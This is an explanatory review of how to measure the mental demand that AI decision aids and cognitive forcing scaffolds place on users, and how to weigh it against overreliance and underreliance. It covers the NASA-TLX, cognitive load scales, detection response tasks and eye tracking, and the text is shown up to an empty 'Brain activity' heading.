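# Mental demand as a cost of AI decision aids: how to measure it and weigh it against overreliance and underreliance

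## What an AI decision aid asks of the person using it

An AI decision aid gives a person advice on a decision that the person then makes. A radiologist reading a mammogram may see regions that software has marked as suspicious, and a loan officer may see an applicant's predicted chance of default. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes an AI that makes a recommendation on a single case, sometimes with an explanation, and a person who then makes the final decision using the facts of the case and whatever the AI has supplied. Such aids can save a lot of work, but reading the advice, checking it and sometimes rejecting it also takes effort. Some designers add further effort on purpose, to stop people accepting wrong advice.

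### One decision, with and without help

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied a decision simple enough to break into parts. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. They chose the ingredient to remove and its replacement, each from a list of about ten options.

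Someone working alone has to recognize what is on the plate, estimate the carbohydrates in each item and pick the one with the most. They then have to find a replacement that meets two criteria at once. The choices also depend on each other, because the new ingredient has to taste like the one it replaces.

With the aid, the screen shows the ingredients that the AI has recognized and four suggested substitutes, each with an estimated carbohydrate reduction and a flavor similarity score. The user no longer has to do most of the estimating, but must decide whether to believe the list. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to identify the main source of carbohydrates correctly 75% of the time. In the other cases, it missed that ingredient and recommended replacing the second-largest source. For example, if the plate holds rice, chicken and carrots but the list shows only chicken and carrots,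 the aid recommends replacing the carrots, and nothing in its figures reveals the mistake. The user can catch it by comparing the list with the photograph.

Checking whether an AI's advice is right takes little time and effort in some tasks but can take much more in others. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many earlier experiments used tasks in which checking the AI's explanation took about as much effort as doing the task by hand. In such tasks, an aid saves effort mainly for people who don't check.

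Buçinca and colleagues also tested versions with a scaffold, which is any addition to a decision aid meant to make the user think more carefully about the task or the advice. In one version, participants made both choices unaided before the AI's suggestion appeared, and could then revise them. They did all the work of deciding alone, then had to read the suggestion and, where it differed from their own choice, work out which was right. Another version held the suggestion back for 30 seconds behind a message that the AI was processing the image. This delayed everyone but added mental effort only for people who used the wait to think. In a third version, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, and anyone who never clicked did the whole task unaided. All three are cognitive forcing functions, the kind of scaffold that interrupts quick acceptance.

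### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

An AI's advice can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. Overreliance means accepting the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives figures for the four cells from an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants rejected the advice on 30.5% of all trials, made up of 20.8% where it was right and 9.7% where it was wrong. They therefore accepted right advice on 54.2% of all trials and wrong advice on 15.3%.

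| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right (75% of trials)** | Appropriate reliance: 54.2% | Underreliance: 20.8% |
| **AI is wrong (25% of trials)** | Overreliance: 15.3% | Appropriate reliance: 9.7% |

These participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they had only a limited ability to tell the two apart. Their responses fell in one of the appropriate cells on 64% of trials, while accepting all the advice would have scored 75%. A designer who looked only at the total would conclude that blind acceptance was the best policy, which is a good reason to keep the four cells separate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance requires both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, while past research has often examined them one at a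 time.

All of these terms describe behavior. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance, which is observable, from trust, which is an attitude. In its example, a bank customer distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Asking people how much they trust an aid therefore doesn't measure any of these behaviors. Schemmer and colleagues also warn that a person who appears to accept correct advice may already have had the same answer.

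Overreliance and underreliance need not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) concerns a chatbot for ASHAs, India's community health workers, and treats overreliance as the more serious failure. A health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. The argument is sound for that setting, but it depends on how well the person can do without the aid. A radiologist who dismisses a correct mark on a scan, for example, may miss a cancer.

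Outcomes can also be a poor guide to whether relying on an AI was "appropriate". Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, so that relying on the AI is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, whatever happens afterwards. Their objection matters most where chance decides much of the result, as with loans, and matters little for the meals, where the photograph shows which ingredient should be removed.

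### Mental demand, workload and cognitive load

Studies of decision aids tend to conflate mental demand, workload and cognitive load. Mental demand is how much thinking a person says a task required. Workload is the overall burden of the task, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Cognitive load is how much of a person's working memory the task takes up. Working memory is the limited store in which people hold and combine new information.

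Workload can rise without an increase in mental demand. A participant who stares at a "processing" message for 30 seconds may be frustrated without having thought any harder. A task can also be difficult without imposing much cognitive load. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* (Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of learning 50 foreign words in an hour, which is hard, but each word can be learned separately, so working memory never has to hold more than one or two pairs. Writing a few simple sentences with the same words takes up far more working memory, because gender, articles and verb endings all affect one another. Many researchers use "cognitive load" loosely to mean workload, and questionnaire wording also varies. Buçinca and colleagues measured mental demand by agreement with the statement "I found this task difficult", which would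 count learning the 50 words as mentally demanding.

Cognitive load theory comes from educational psychology, where researchers have traditionally divided the load into three parts:

- Intrinsic load comes from the task itself. It depends on how many elements a person must consider together, and on what that person already knows. A dietitian may see a familiar dish where a novice sees six ingredients to weigh up.
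- Extraneous load comes from the way the task is presented. An aid that put the photograph on one page and the list of ingredients on another would add load of this kind, and better design could remove it.
- Germane load is the working memory spent on understanding.

In 1998, John Sweller and his co-authors treated germane load as a separate load that added to the total, filling the working memory that a clearer presentation had freed. If so, the total should have stayed the same when extraneous load fell, but numerous studies found that it dropped. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, therefore redefined germane load as the working memory a person devotes to the intrinsic part of the task, rather than a separate load. *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?*, a study of biology lessons, also supports a model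 with only intrinsic and extraneous load.

Some work on AI still uses the older version of the theory. Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024), in *AI as Extraherics*, propose systems that increase germane load by posing questions or offering other perspectives instead of direct answers. They add that the same system could save effort elsewhere, for instance by correcting small errors in a document while questioning the writer about its content. The aim is reasonable under either version, but the 2019 revision changes how to interpret a measurement of load. Under the revision, a rise in total load after a designer adds a scaffold has two possible explanations. Users may have taken on a part of the problem that they had been leaving to the AI, or the scaffold may have given them clutter to deal with. A single score for total load cannot show which occurred.

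Clutter is the only mental demand that is plainly bad. A user who accepts every suggestion unread does almost no mental work, but also lets all of the AI's mistakes into the final decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite education research in which students preferred passive instruction and thought they learned more from it, but learned more from active instruction that demanded more of them.

Other findings from education suggest the opposite. Novices often learn more from studying a worked solution than from solving the same problem themselves, because searching for the next step uses up working memory. Sweller and colleagues note that worked examples help experts less. An AI's answer with a good explanation resembles a worked example, so making a novice struggle before seeing it might add effort with little benefit. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to decision aids, because the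 theory is about learning and a loan officer's main job is to get today's application right.

### Fast and slow thinking

Forcing functions grew out of dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking that relies on shortcuts from slow, deliberate thinking that takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues reasoned that people seldom think slowly about each recommendation and explanation, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of its competence. An explanation can therefore raise confidence merely by being there. Medicine already used checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requests to rule out an alternative to counter hasty judgment, and the researchers adapted the idea to AI advice. The theory has weak points. De Neys's review, *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022), finds no solid evidence for the common assumption that fast thinking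 cannot produce some answers. Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do, and that training doctors to avoid biases has helped inconsistently. Slowing down won't help someone estimate the carbohydrates in a meal if they don't know how many are in its ingredients. Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a rival account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits and overrely when the effort outweighs them.

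### The claim to be tested

On either account, a scaffold works by getting people to put in effort they would otherwise have saved. Fok and Weld list increased cognitive load as a drawback of cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that the forcing functions of Buçinca and colleagues reduced reliance on correct as well as incorrect advice. Together, these remarks amount to the general claim that scaffolds that cut overreliance also raise workload and underreliance.

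That is three claims, and each needs different evidence. Testing whether the scaffold reduces overreliance requires cases in which the AI is wrong, and testing whether it increases underreliance requires cases in which the AI is right. Testing whether it increases workload requires a measure of burden and a comparison with the same aid without the scaffold. Buçinca and colleagues predicted a trade-off between how acceptable people found a design and how well they performed when the AI was wrong, but acceptability is not a measure of burden, because people can dislike an interface without finding it demanding.

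Any of the three claims could hold without the others. A blunt warning that the AI makes mistakes might make users more suspicious of everything, which would reduce overreliance and increase underreliance with hardly any extra thought. A pointless delay might add to the workload without changing overreliance or underreliance. A scaffold that pointed users to the right part of the photograph might reduce overreliance with almost no extra mental effort.

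Few studies can have measured overreliance, underreliance and mental demand together. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 13 reported overreliance as a measure, 8 reported underreliance and 5 reported mental demand. Some of the others measured the rejection of good advice under different names, so underreliance is covered a little better than the count suggests. But the review excluded studies without an objective measure of appropriate reliance, and coverage in the wider literature is probably less complete.

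## Asking people how demanding the task was

The simplest way to learn how much an aid demands of its users is to ask them. Researchers mostly do this with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a six-item questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. They developed it for aviation, but its use soon spread to other fields. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies that had used or discussed the questionnaire, about a quarter of which examined systems such as automation and decision aids.

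The questionnaire is still becoming more common. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 522 papers that used it between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. That is 5.4% of everything CHI published in those years, and in 2024 the share was nearly 10%. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) found 270 CHI papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload, and only two of them used anything other than this questionnaire.

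### Six ratings and one score

People rate each item from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The ratings and weights below are for a hypothetical user who has just replaced an ingredient in a meal with an AI's help.

| Item | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task required | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 10 | 0 | 0 |
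| Temporal demand | How much time pressure its pace created | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | How successful the user felt, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | How hard the user had to work to do that well | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed the user felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | | 280 | 15 | 900 |

The raw TLX is the plain average of the six ratings, which is 280 ÷ 6, or 46.7.

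The original procedure adds a second step. The user sees all 15 pairs of items and picks the item in each pair that contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times the user picked it, so it ranges from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. This user chose mental demand in all five of its pairs and never chose physical demand. Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the products and dividing by 15 gives a weighted score of 60.0. This is higher than the raw score because the user gave high ratings to the most heavily weighted items.

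Now suppose the figures are averages over many users, and the designer adds a scaffold. Mental demand rises by 18 points to 98, and frustration falls by 18 points to 32, perhaps because users feel surer of their choices. The ratings still add up to 280, so the raw TLX stays at 46.7. A designer who looked only at that number would conclude that the scaffold had not increased users' workload, although they had to think much harder.

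Weighting doesn't reliably fix this. With the weights in the table, the score would rise from 60.0 to 64.8. If users cared more about frustration, and the weights for frustration and mental demand were swapped, it would fall from 52.0 to 47.2. Only the separate ratings clearly show the rise in mental demand.

### Whether to collect the weights

Few researchers still weight the NASA-TLX ratings. Of the 75 CHI papers that Babaei and colleagues sampled for closer reading, two reported using the weighted version and 14 the raw one, while most of the others gave too little detail to tell. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and she concluded that researchers could use either. Hart and Staveland had introduced the weights partly to reduce the variation between people, but a later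 analysis cited by Babaei and colleagues attributed the improvement to averaging the items, which the raw score also does.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend the full TLX procedure, which uses 15 pairwise comparisons to weight the ratings. Twenty people from visualization research groups completed a chart-reading task, filled in one version of the TLX about it, and then used the full TLX to rate the questionnaire itself. The seven who compared the pairs one at a time spent a median of 156 seconds on the questionnaire, against 81 seconds for the ten who only gave ratings. The seven also found it more frustrating, with a median rating of 70 against 40. But their weighted score for the chart task was 65.3, while the raw average of the same ratings was 51.8. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo argue that the weights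 add information about what each person found burdensome, and that showing all 15 pairs on one page could reduce the annoyance, though only three people tried that version.

The weights carry information, but a gap of 13 points doesn't show that the higher score is better. The raw score is the safer default for comparing an aid with and without a scaffold. If users reweight the items for each version, the weighted score can change because their priorities changed, even when every rating stays the same.

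### Altered versions

The performance item is easy to score wrongly because "good" is at the low end, while the other five items run from low to high. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of people working with machine partners, uses seven-point items and has its success item run from "very low" to "very high". Averaging the answers without first reversing that item would count success as workload. In the worked example, this mistake turns a performance rating of 30 into 70 and raises the raw score from 46.7 to 53.3. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of doctors using an AI aid, keeps the original direction and prints a reminder next to the item.

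Even when its scale runs in the right direction, the performance item is awkward in research on reliance because it records how well people think they did. Users who accept wrong advice without noticing may report success, which lowers their workload score. A scaffold that makes users doubt their answers could raise the score without adding any work, by leading them to rate their performance as worse and their frustration, which includes feeling insecure, as higher.

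Researchers also drop items, usually physical demand in studies where people sit at a screen. In the worked example, leaving it out raises the raw score from 46.7 to 54.0 with no change in the task. Physical demand can still matter in screen-based work. In *Cognitive Load and Productivity Implications in Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Schmidhuber, Schlögl and Ploder (2021) gave 22 people the same business software, half of them with a chatbot to help. The chatbot users found the tasks over three times as physically demanding as the others did, probably because they had to type out their requests. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo accept that dropping the item can make sense in a one-off comparison of two designs, but the result can't be compared with earlier studies.

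The number of points on the scale varies as well. Fourteen of the 75 papers in Babaei and colleagues' sample had changed it, most often to seven. NASA may be partly responsible, since one of its published versions describes the items as seven-point scales. Subtracting 1, dividing by 6 and multiplying by 100 converts a seven-point rating to the original scale, so a rating of 4 becomes 50. Dividing by 7 instead, without subtracting 1, gives 57. On a five-point scale each step is worth 25 points, so an average difference of 5 points appears only if one user in five moves a whole step. Even a correct conversion is approximate, because people may use a coarse scale differently from a fine one. *Design Matters* (2025) reports that the visual design of the scale and the rounding of ratings affect TLX results. Kuo and colleagues add up the six ratings instead of averaging them, so the user in the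 table would score 280.

Other changes alter the question. In *Advising Agent for Service-Providing Live-Chat Operators* (2021), a study of an AI that advises customer-service staff, a rating of 0 means that a factor did not affect the workload, and 100 means that it contributed heavily. That is close to what people judge when they compare the factors in the 15 pairs. Someone whose task was easy but entirely mental could reasonably rate mental demand high on this version and low on the original.

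Some studies of AI advice replace the questionnaire with a single statement. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, had people rate their agreement with "I found this task difficult." A short item suits a long experiment, but a task can be difficult for reasons other than the thinking it takes. Agreement ratings also depend on how sure the person is that "difficult" is the right word, as well as on how difficult the task was. If one scaffold raises agreement by half a point and another raises the TLX mental demand item by eight points, the two results can't show which was more demanding.

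### What a TLX score measures

Babaei and colleagues doubt that researchers agree on what they are measuring. They cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload, and the papers in their sample used 22 terms for what the TLX measured, including "task difficulty" and "cognitive load". Hart accepts that the experts are confused and expects participants to be at least as confused. The questionnaire therefore has six items, and some combination of them should cover what most people experience as workload.

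De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, proposes that workload is largely an operational concept, meaning that it is defined mostly by how it is measured. On this view, researchers can compare two versions of an aid if they use the same questionnaire in the same way, but they have no reason to expect different questionnaires to agree. According to Babaei and colleagues, de Winter also suggested that the TLX may be popular because NASA's name brought it a wide audience early on, and researchers then chose it because so many others had. If so, its wide use is weak evidence of its quality.

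The development of the NASA-TLX also falls short of what researchers now expect. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a university catalog of questionnaires, gives it 38% on a checklist of good practice in building scales. Babaei and colleagues object that Hart and Staveland limited the scale to six items in advance, to keep it short, and may have left out things that matter. These criticisms are fair, but a scale developed this way may still detect differences in workload.

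Babaei and colleagues tested whether raw TLX scores reflect how demanding a task is in an online experiment with 98 people. Participants typed sentences with a single key, pressing it when the right group of letters lit up. Each group stayed lit for 1,000 milliseconds in the easy version and 500 in the hard one. People doing the hard version needed about twice as many steps per letter, so it was clearly harder. Yet their average raw TLX score was 48, against 52 for the easy version, and the difference was not statistically significant. The TLX scores also correlated only weakly (0.23) with the same people's scores on a newer workload questionnaire.

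Kuo and colleagues found the opposite with 162 people, 54 per task, who did one of three tasks: drafting an email, shopping on a website or solving a mystery with a chatbot. Everyone did a basic version of their task, a version in which the task itself was more complex, and a version with added clutter. In the cluttered mystery task, for example, the chatbot repeated each request back to the user, summarized what it had just shown and kept inviting the next step. In all three tasks, participants gave both the complex and the cluttered versions significantly higher raw TLX scores than the basic one.

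The results most likely disagree because Kuo and colleagues' participants experienced all three versions, while those in the typing experiment saw only the easy or the hard one. People who have seen only one version must decide for themselves what counts as high, and Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scales prone to miss differences. The tasks were also very different, which may explain part of the gap. Many studies of scaffolds give each version to a separate group, so when they find no difference in TLX scores, that is weak evidence that the scaffold added no mental demand. Babaei and colleagues also note that they had 98 participants, far more than the 20 or so in a typical CHI experiment.

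Another complaint is that the items overlap. In the typing experiment, mental demand and effort added almost nothing to what the other items covered. Hart replies that the items correlate because they all measure aspects of the same underlying thing. MeasuringU, a user-research firm, advises researchers to assume that the six items form one dimension unless an analysis shows otherwise. That is reasonable as a general rule, but items can still move in different directions when a design changes. In Schmidhuber and colleagues' study, chatbot users scored higher than the other group on physical demand and lower on mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. A scaffold that adds thinking and removes irritation could similarly raise mental demand while lowering frustration.

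A single score is even harder to interpret on its own. Babaei and colleagues summarize two reviews that give reference values. In Hertzum's 2021 review of 556 papers, the average was 42, which would put the user in the table slightly above average. In Grier's 2015 review of 237 papers, scores ranged from 6.2 to 88.5. Typical values in both reviews depended on the kind of task, so an average over flying, surgery and web browsing is a poor standard for an aid that advises on loans. Two groups in Grier's review who had only waited scored 12.0 and 14.8, so a screen that makes users wait may raise the score even if they do nothing in the meantime.

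Hart sees no prospect yet of a "redline", a score above which workload is too high for any task. Designers also can't assume that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in workload. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a rise in score from 60 to 80 does not necessarily mean that workload grew by a third, or by as much as it did between 40 and 60.

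Given these findings, the TLX can show that people found one version of an aid more burdensome than another, especially if they have tried both. It cannot show whether a scaffold's burden is acceptable or whether the added load was useful thinking or clutter. In Kuo and colleagues' experiment, changes that added useful thinking and changes that added clutter both raised the total score. The separate items did not help to distinguish them either, because in both the email and website tasks, the version that was more demanding overall was also more demanding on every item.

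### Scales that separate the kinds of load

For studies of cognitive load, Babaei and colleagues recommend scales from cognitive load theory. The shortest, which Fred Paas introduced in 1992, is a single nine-point rating of how much mental effort the person invested, from "very, very low" to "very, very high". It takes a few seconds, so a researcher can repeat it after every case. If the researcher only wants a total, a single item may be no cruder than the TLX, since MeasuringU notes that TLX scores correlate with those from a one-item scale of overall workload. But the Paas item measures only effort, so a user who gives up on checking the advice because checking is too hard may truthfully report little effort.

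Two longer questionnaires are meant to measure intrinsic, extraneous and germane load separately. The ten items in Leppink and colleagues' 2013 questionnaire cover how complex the material was, how unclear the instructions were, and how much the activity improved the person's understanding. Klepsch and colleagues published two versions of theirs in 2017. In one, participants learn the difference between the kinds of load and then rate each directly. In the other, they respond to several plainly worded statements without training. Training seems practical for a small group of doctors rating many cases, but less so for online volunteers spending ten minutes on the study.

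Peter Gerjets and colleagues adapted three TLX items. As Yatani and colleagues describe them, people rate how much mental and physical activity the task required (intrinsic load), how much effort it took to navigate the learning environment (extraneous load), and how hard they had to work to understand the contents (germane load). Yatani and colleagues suggest that researchers could adopt this version immediately because so many already know the TLX.

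For a decision aid, the navigation item is the most useful of the three. If a scaffold raises scores on it, the designer has probably added clutter. The understanding item is harder to interpret, because a badly written explanation also takes hard work to understand. The 2019 revision of the theory no longer treats germane load as a separate quantity, so the item is best read as a report of effort, which may or may not have helped.

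All of these scales come from education, so their items mention things like a "learning environment" and unclear "instructions", which don't apply to a loan officer using a decision aid. Researchers have to rewrite the items and, as Hart warned about modified versions of the TLX, check the new scale before relying on it. At the least, a pilot study could give people one version of the aid with deliberate clutter and another with harder cases, and check whether ratings change on the item meant to measure each.

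### Using the questionnaire in a study of reliance

The TLX is meant for use during a task or straight after it. In most experiments, the best time is after each block of cases with one version of the aid, before participants learn how many they got right, because a poor result can make the work seem harder in retrospect. Half the participants should start with the scaffold and half without it, because a demanding block can affect the ratings of the next one. Hart also recommends giving people explicit experiences or instructions to anchor the scale. For example, a researcher could have everyone do one easy and one hard case unaided before the first block.

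A rating for a whole block of cases is roughly an average, and nobody knows how much the worst moments count in it. If the scaffold appears on only one case in ten, its effect may not show up in the block rating. Asking after every case avoids this but soon becomes a burden. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's participants took 81 seconds to give the six ratings, so at that rate 20 cases would add 27 minutes. A good compromise is to ask the mental demand item alone after each case and the full questionnaire after each block. The case-by-case ratings also show whether users thought harder when the AI was wrong, which a block rating cannot.

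Questionnaires like the TLX are harder to use during long, continuous work. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 34 finance professionals who spent several hours on a valuation with an AI's help. The researchers decided against the TLX because repeated questionnaires would have disrupted the work, and a single one at the end could not have shown how the load changed over time.

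The wording should stay as close to the original as possible, with the definition of each item on the screen and the ends of the performance item clearly marked. Examples that fit the job can help. The clinical study adds "connecting patient data" to its mental demand item, which helps doctors see what kind of thinking counts. The examples should be identical for every version of the aid and should not mention the scaffold, or they may prompt people to report the effect the researcher is looking for. The medium should also stay the same. Babaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave higher ratings on a computer than on paper, although Pahr and Di Bartolomeo say the same experiment found the two comparable.

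Researchers disagree about whether to report the scale's items separately. Hart considers separate reporting a strength of the scale because it helps designers find the source of a problem. Babaei and colleagues argue that mental demand alone is not workload and that comparisons of workload need the overall score. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo add that testing six items requires a stricter significance threshold. The usual correction would lower it from 0.05 to about 0.008.

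These positions are compatible in an evaluation of a scaffold. The researcher can name mental demand in advance as the main measure, because it is the drawback being studied, and test it at the ordinary significance threshold. The raw TLX then separately measures overall burden, and the researcher can report the other five items in a table, with averages and margins of error, as clues to what else changed. Because the ratings are not evenly spaced, Babaei and colleagues recommend rank-based tests, or models for ordered categories, over the usual comparison of means. They also ask researchers to state which version of the TLX they used, how they changed it and whether they applied weights, and to publish the individual responses.

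None of this separates the work of deciding from the work of dealing with the scaffold. *Advancing NASA-TLX* (2024) describes a questionnaire for virtual and augmented reality that could serve as a model. It keeps the six original items in panels labeled "task" and adds five new ones, such as ease of use, in panels labeled "technology". In the meal study, the equivalent would be to ask how mentally demanding it was to choose the ingredients, and then how mentally demanding it was to use the system. People can answer both questions with or without a scaffold, so their answers can be compared between the two conditions. A question about the scaffold, such as how much thought its prompts required, makes sense only to those who saw it.

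Users won't always be able to separate the effort of the task from the effort of using the interface. If the aid makes them choose an ingredient before it shows its advice, that choice is part of both, and some people will count the effort in both answers while others count it in only one. The researcher can still compare answers to the first question across versions, but should treat answers to the second as a rough guide to whether the interface got in the way.

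## Measuring effort without a questionnaire

A questionnaire records only the effort that people noticed and still remember. To measure effort as it happens, researchers time the work, add a second task or attach sensors to the body. These methods are indirect, as are the estimates Lepine and colleagues made from chat transcripts, which they call proxies. Each method measures something that usually changes when people think harder but can also change for other reasons.

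### Time on task

Time is very easy to measure because the software can log it. A simple score is the number of seconds between when the advice appears and when the person gives a final answer. Using each person's median over many cases keeps a single interruption, such as a phone call, from distorting the score.

Time is a poor measure of effort, though. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment slowed everyone down, whether or not they used it to think. Conversely, someone who has already worked out that the rice contains the most carbohydrates may accept a matching suggestion within two seconds, and timing from when the suggestion appears would leave out their earlier thinking. Times also depend on how fast people read and type, how long the explanation is and how quickly the AI responds.

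Subtracting the forced wait from the time per case doesn't reliably give thinking time, because users may also think during the wait. Suppose they take 15 seconds per case with the plain aid and 42 seconds with the delay, of which 30 are the wait. They may have thought for anywhere between 12 and 42 seconds, so the log isn't enough to tell whether they thought for longer than before.

A log is more informative when it is divided into stages. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that sorted programmers' work with an AI assistant into 12 activities and found that checking its suggestions took 22.4% of the time. A log is also more reliable than people's own estimates. In a 2025 trial that the paper cites, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, but they believed afterwards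 that the tools had made them 20% faster.

Every study should record how long users take, because they lose that time whether or not they spend it thinking. A loan officer who waits 30 seconds on each of 100 applications loses 50 minutes.

### A second task done at the same time

People who are concentrating hard respond more slowly to anything else. The detection response task, which researchers developed to study distracted drivers, uses this to measure how much attention a main task leaves over. A signal arrives every three to five seconds, and the participant presses a button strapped to a finger or thumb. Under the scoring rules in ISO 17488, an international standard, a press within 100 milliseconds of the signal is too fast to count as a response, and a signal with no press within 2,500 milliseconds counts as missed.

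Suppose a participant hears five tones while using an aid. They respond to the first three after 410, 450 and 490 milliseconds, press the button 85 milliseconds after the fourth, and ignore the fifth. The average reaction time for the three valid responses is 450 milliseconds, and the fifth tone is a miss. Some researchers discard the 85-millisecond press and others count it as a second miss, so they should state which rule they used.

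The next table gives invented averages for a group of people who did the meal task with tones playing. The scaffold made them choose an ingredient before the advice appeared.

| Condition | Reaction time | Slower than tone alone by | Tones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone alone | 320 ms | – | 1% |
| Tone and aid | 450 ms | 130 ms | 4% |
| Tone, aid and scaffold | 495 ms | 175 ms | 9% |

The scaffold slowed reactions by a further 45 milliseconds, or 10%, and more than doubled the misses. Both results suggest that it left people with less attention to spare. The 10% slowdown doesn't show that effort rose by 10%, because nobody knows how milliseconds convert into effort. To find out whether the aid saved any effort, the researcher would need a fourth condition in which people did the meal task without it.

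Missed signals can hide a slowdown. If people stop responding at the hardest moments, those moments drop out of the average, and the remaining reaction times look faster than they should. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports a study on public roads in which 26 drivers (six of the 32 recruited were excluded) responded to a vibration on the collarbone while they followed a map, talked to Google's Gemini Live voice assistant or did a hard memory task. Two of the study's five authors work for Google. Average response times were 0.886 seconds with the map alone, 0.989 during long conversations with the AI and 1.034 during the memory task. The last two did not differ significantly, but drivers missed significantly more signals during the memory task (52%) than during the AI conversations (43%).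 They missed 29% even with the map alone, which is far too many to rely on response times alone.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), twenty computer science students each studied six short Java programs, three of them with Google's Gemini chatbot available, and then answered questions about each program without the chatbot. The signal was a vibration from a small motor on the shoulder or arm, which interferes less with reading than a flash would. Reaction times were 11.2% longer in the tasks with AI, with a gap of 12.7% during reading and 6.9% during the questions. White and colleagues interpret the 6.9% gap as extra mental demand that outlasts the use of AI. A simpler possible explanation is that about a quarter of the participants had let the chatbot's explanations replace reading the code, which could have left them more to work out when the questions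 came.

Typing is a problem for this method because people can't easily press the button while using a keyboard. Only the students using AI had to type, and White and colleagues removed the periods when they were typing. Keeping those periods would have raised the estimated effect from 11.2% to 13.5%. A scaffold that asks users to type their reasons would create the same distortion.

A second task can, however, help researchers tell whether users are thinking during a forced wait, which timing alone cannot do. If reaction times during the wait fall almost to the level measured with the tone alone, users are probably resting, and if they stay near 450 milliseconds, users are probably still thinking. The researcher should score the wait separately, because averaging in seconds of rest would make the delayed version look less demanding than the plain aid, even if the decision itself took just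 as much thought. Reaction time reflects how hard people are working at a given moment, so it may not change if a scaffold makes them work equally hard for twice as long.

However, the second task adds work of its own, as Kuo and colleagues point out. Someone listening for tones may check the AI's advice less carefully, which would change the reliance the study is meant to measure. It is safer to play the tones in some blocks of cases and score reliance in others. The method is most worthwhile for aids that people will use while watching something else, such as a road or a patient.

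### Pupils and gaze

An eye tracker records pupil size and where the person is looking. Pupils widen with mental effort. *RTMS* (2026), a paper on a system that helps students debug programs, cites evidence that pupil size follows changes in difficulty within seconds, and work in which wide pupils during a demanding task predicted later errors. The score is usually the change from a baseline taken just before each case. Light also changes pupil size, often by more than thinking does, so a scaffold that opens a bright panel can shrink the pupils while making the user think harder. Every version of the aid therefore needs the same screen brightness, and the room needs steady lighting.

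Gaze data consist of fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. According to *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), longer fixations indicate that people find something hard to process, and more saccades indicate searching or re-reading. A badly organized screen could cause both.

Blinks are harder to interpret. Burelli and colleagues explain that people blink less when reading something demanding on a screen, but that blinking can increase with load in physical or listening tasks. A drop in blinking could therefore mean more effort with a written explanation but less with a spoken one.

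Gaze location is probably the most useful eye-tracking measure for a decision aid. In the meal task, a user who never looks at the photograph after the AI's list appears is unlikely to have checked the list against it. Looking back at the photograph doesn't prove that the user compared the two, but it is much more direct evidence of checking than pupil width. An eye tracker is therefore worth using when the evidence needed to check the advice has a fixed place on the screen.

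### Brain activity

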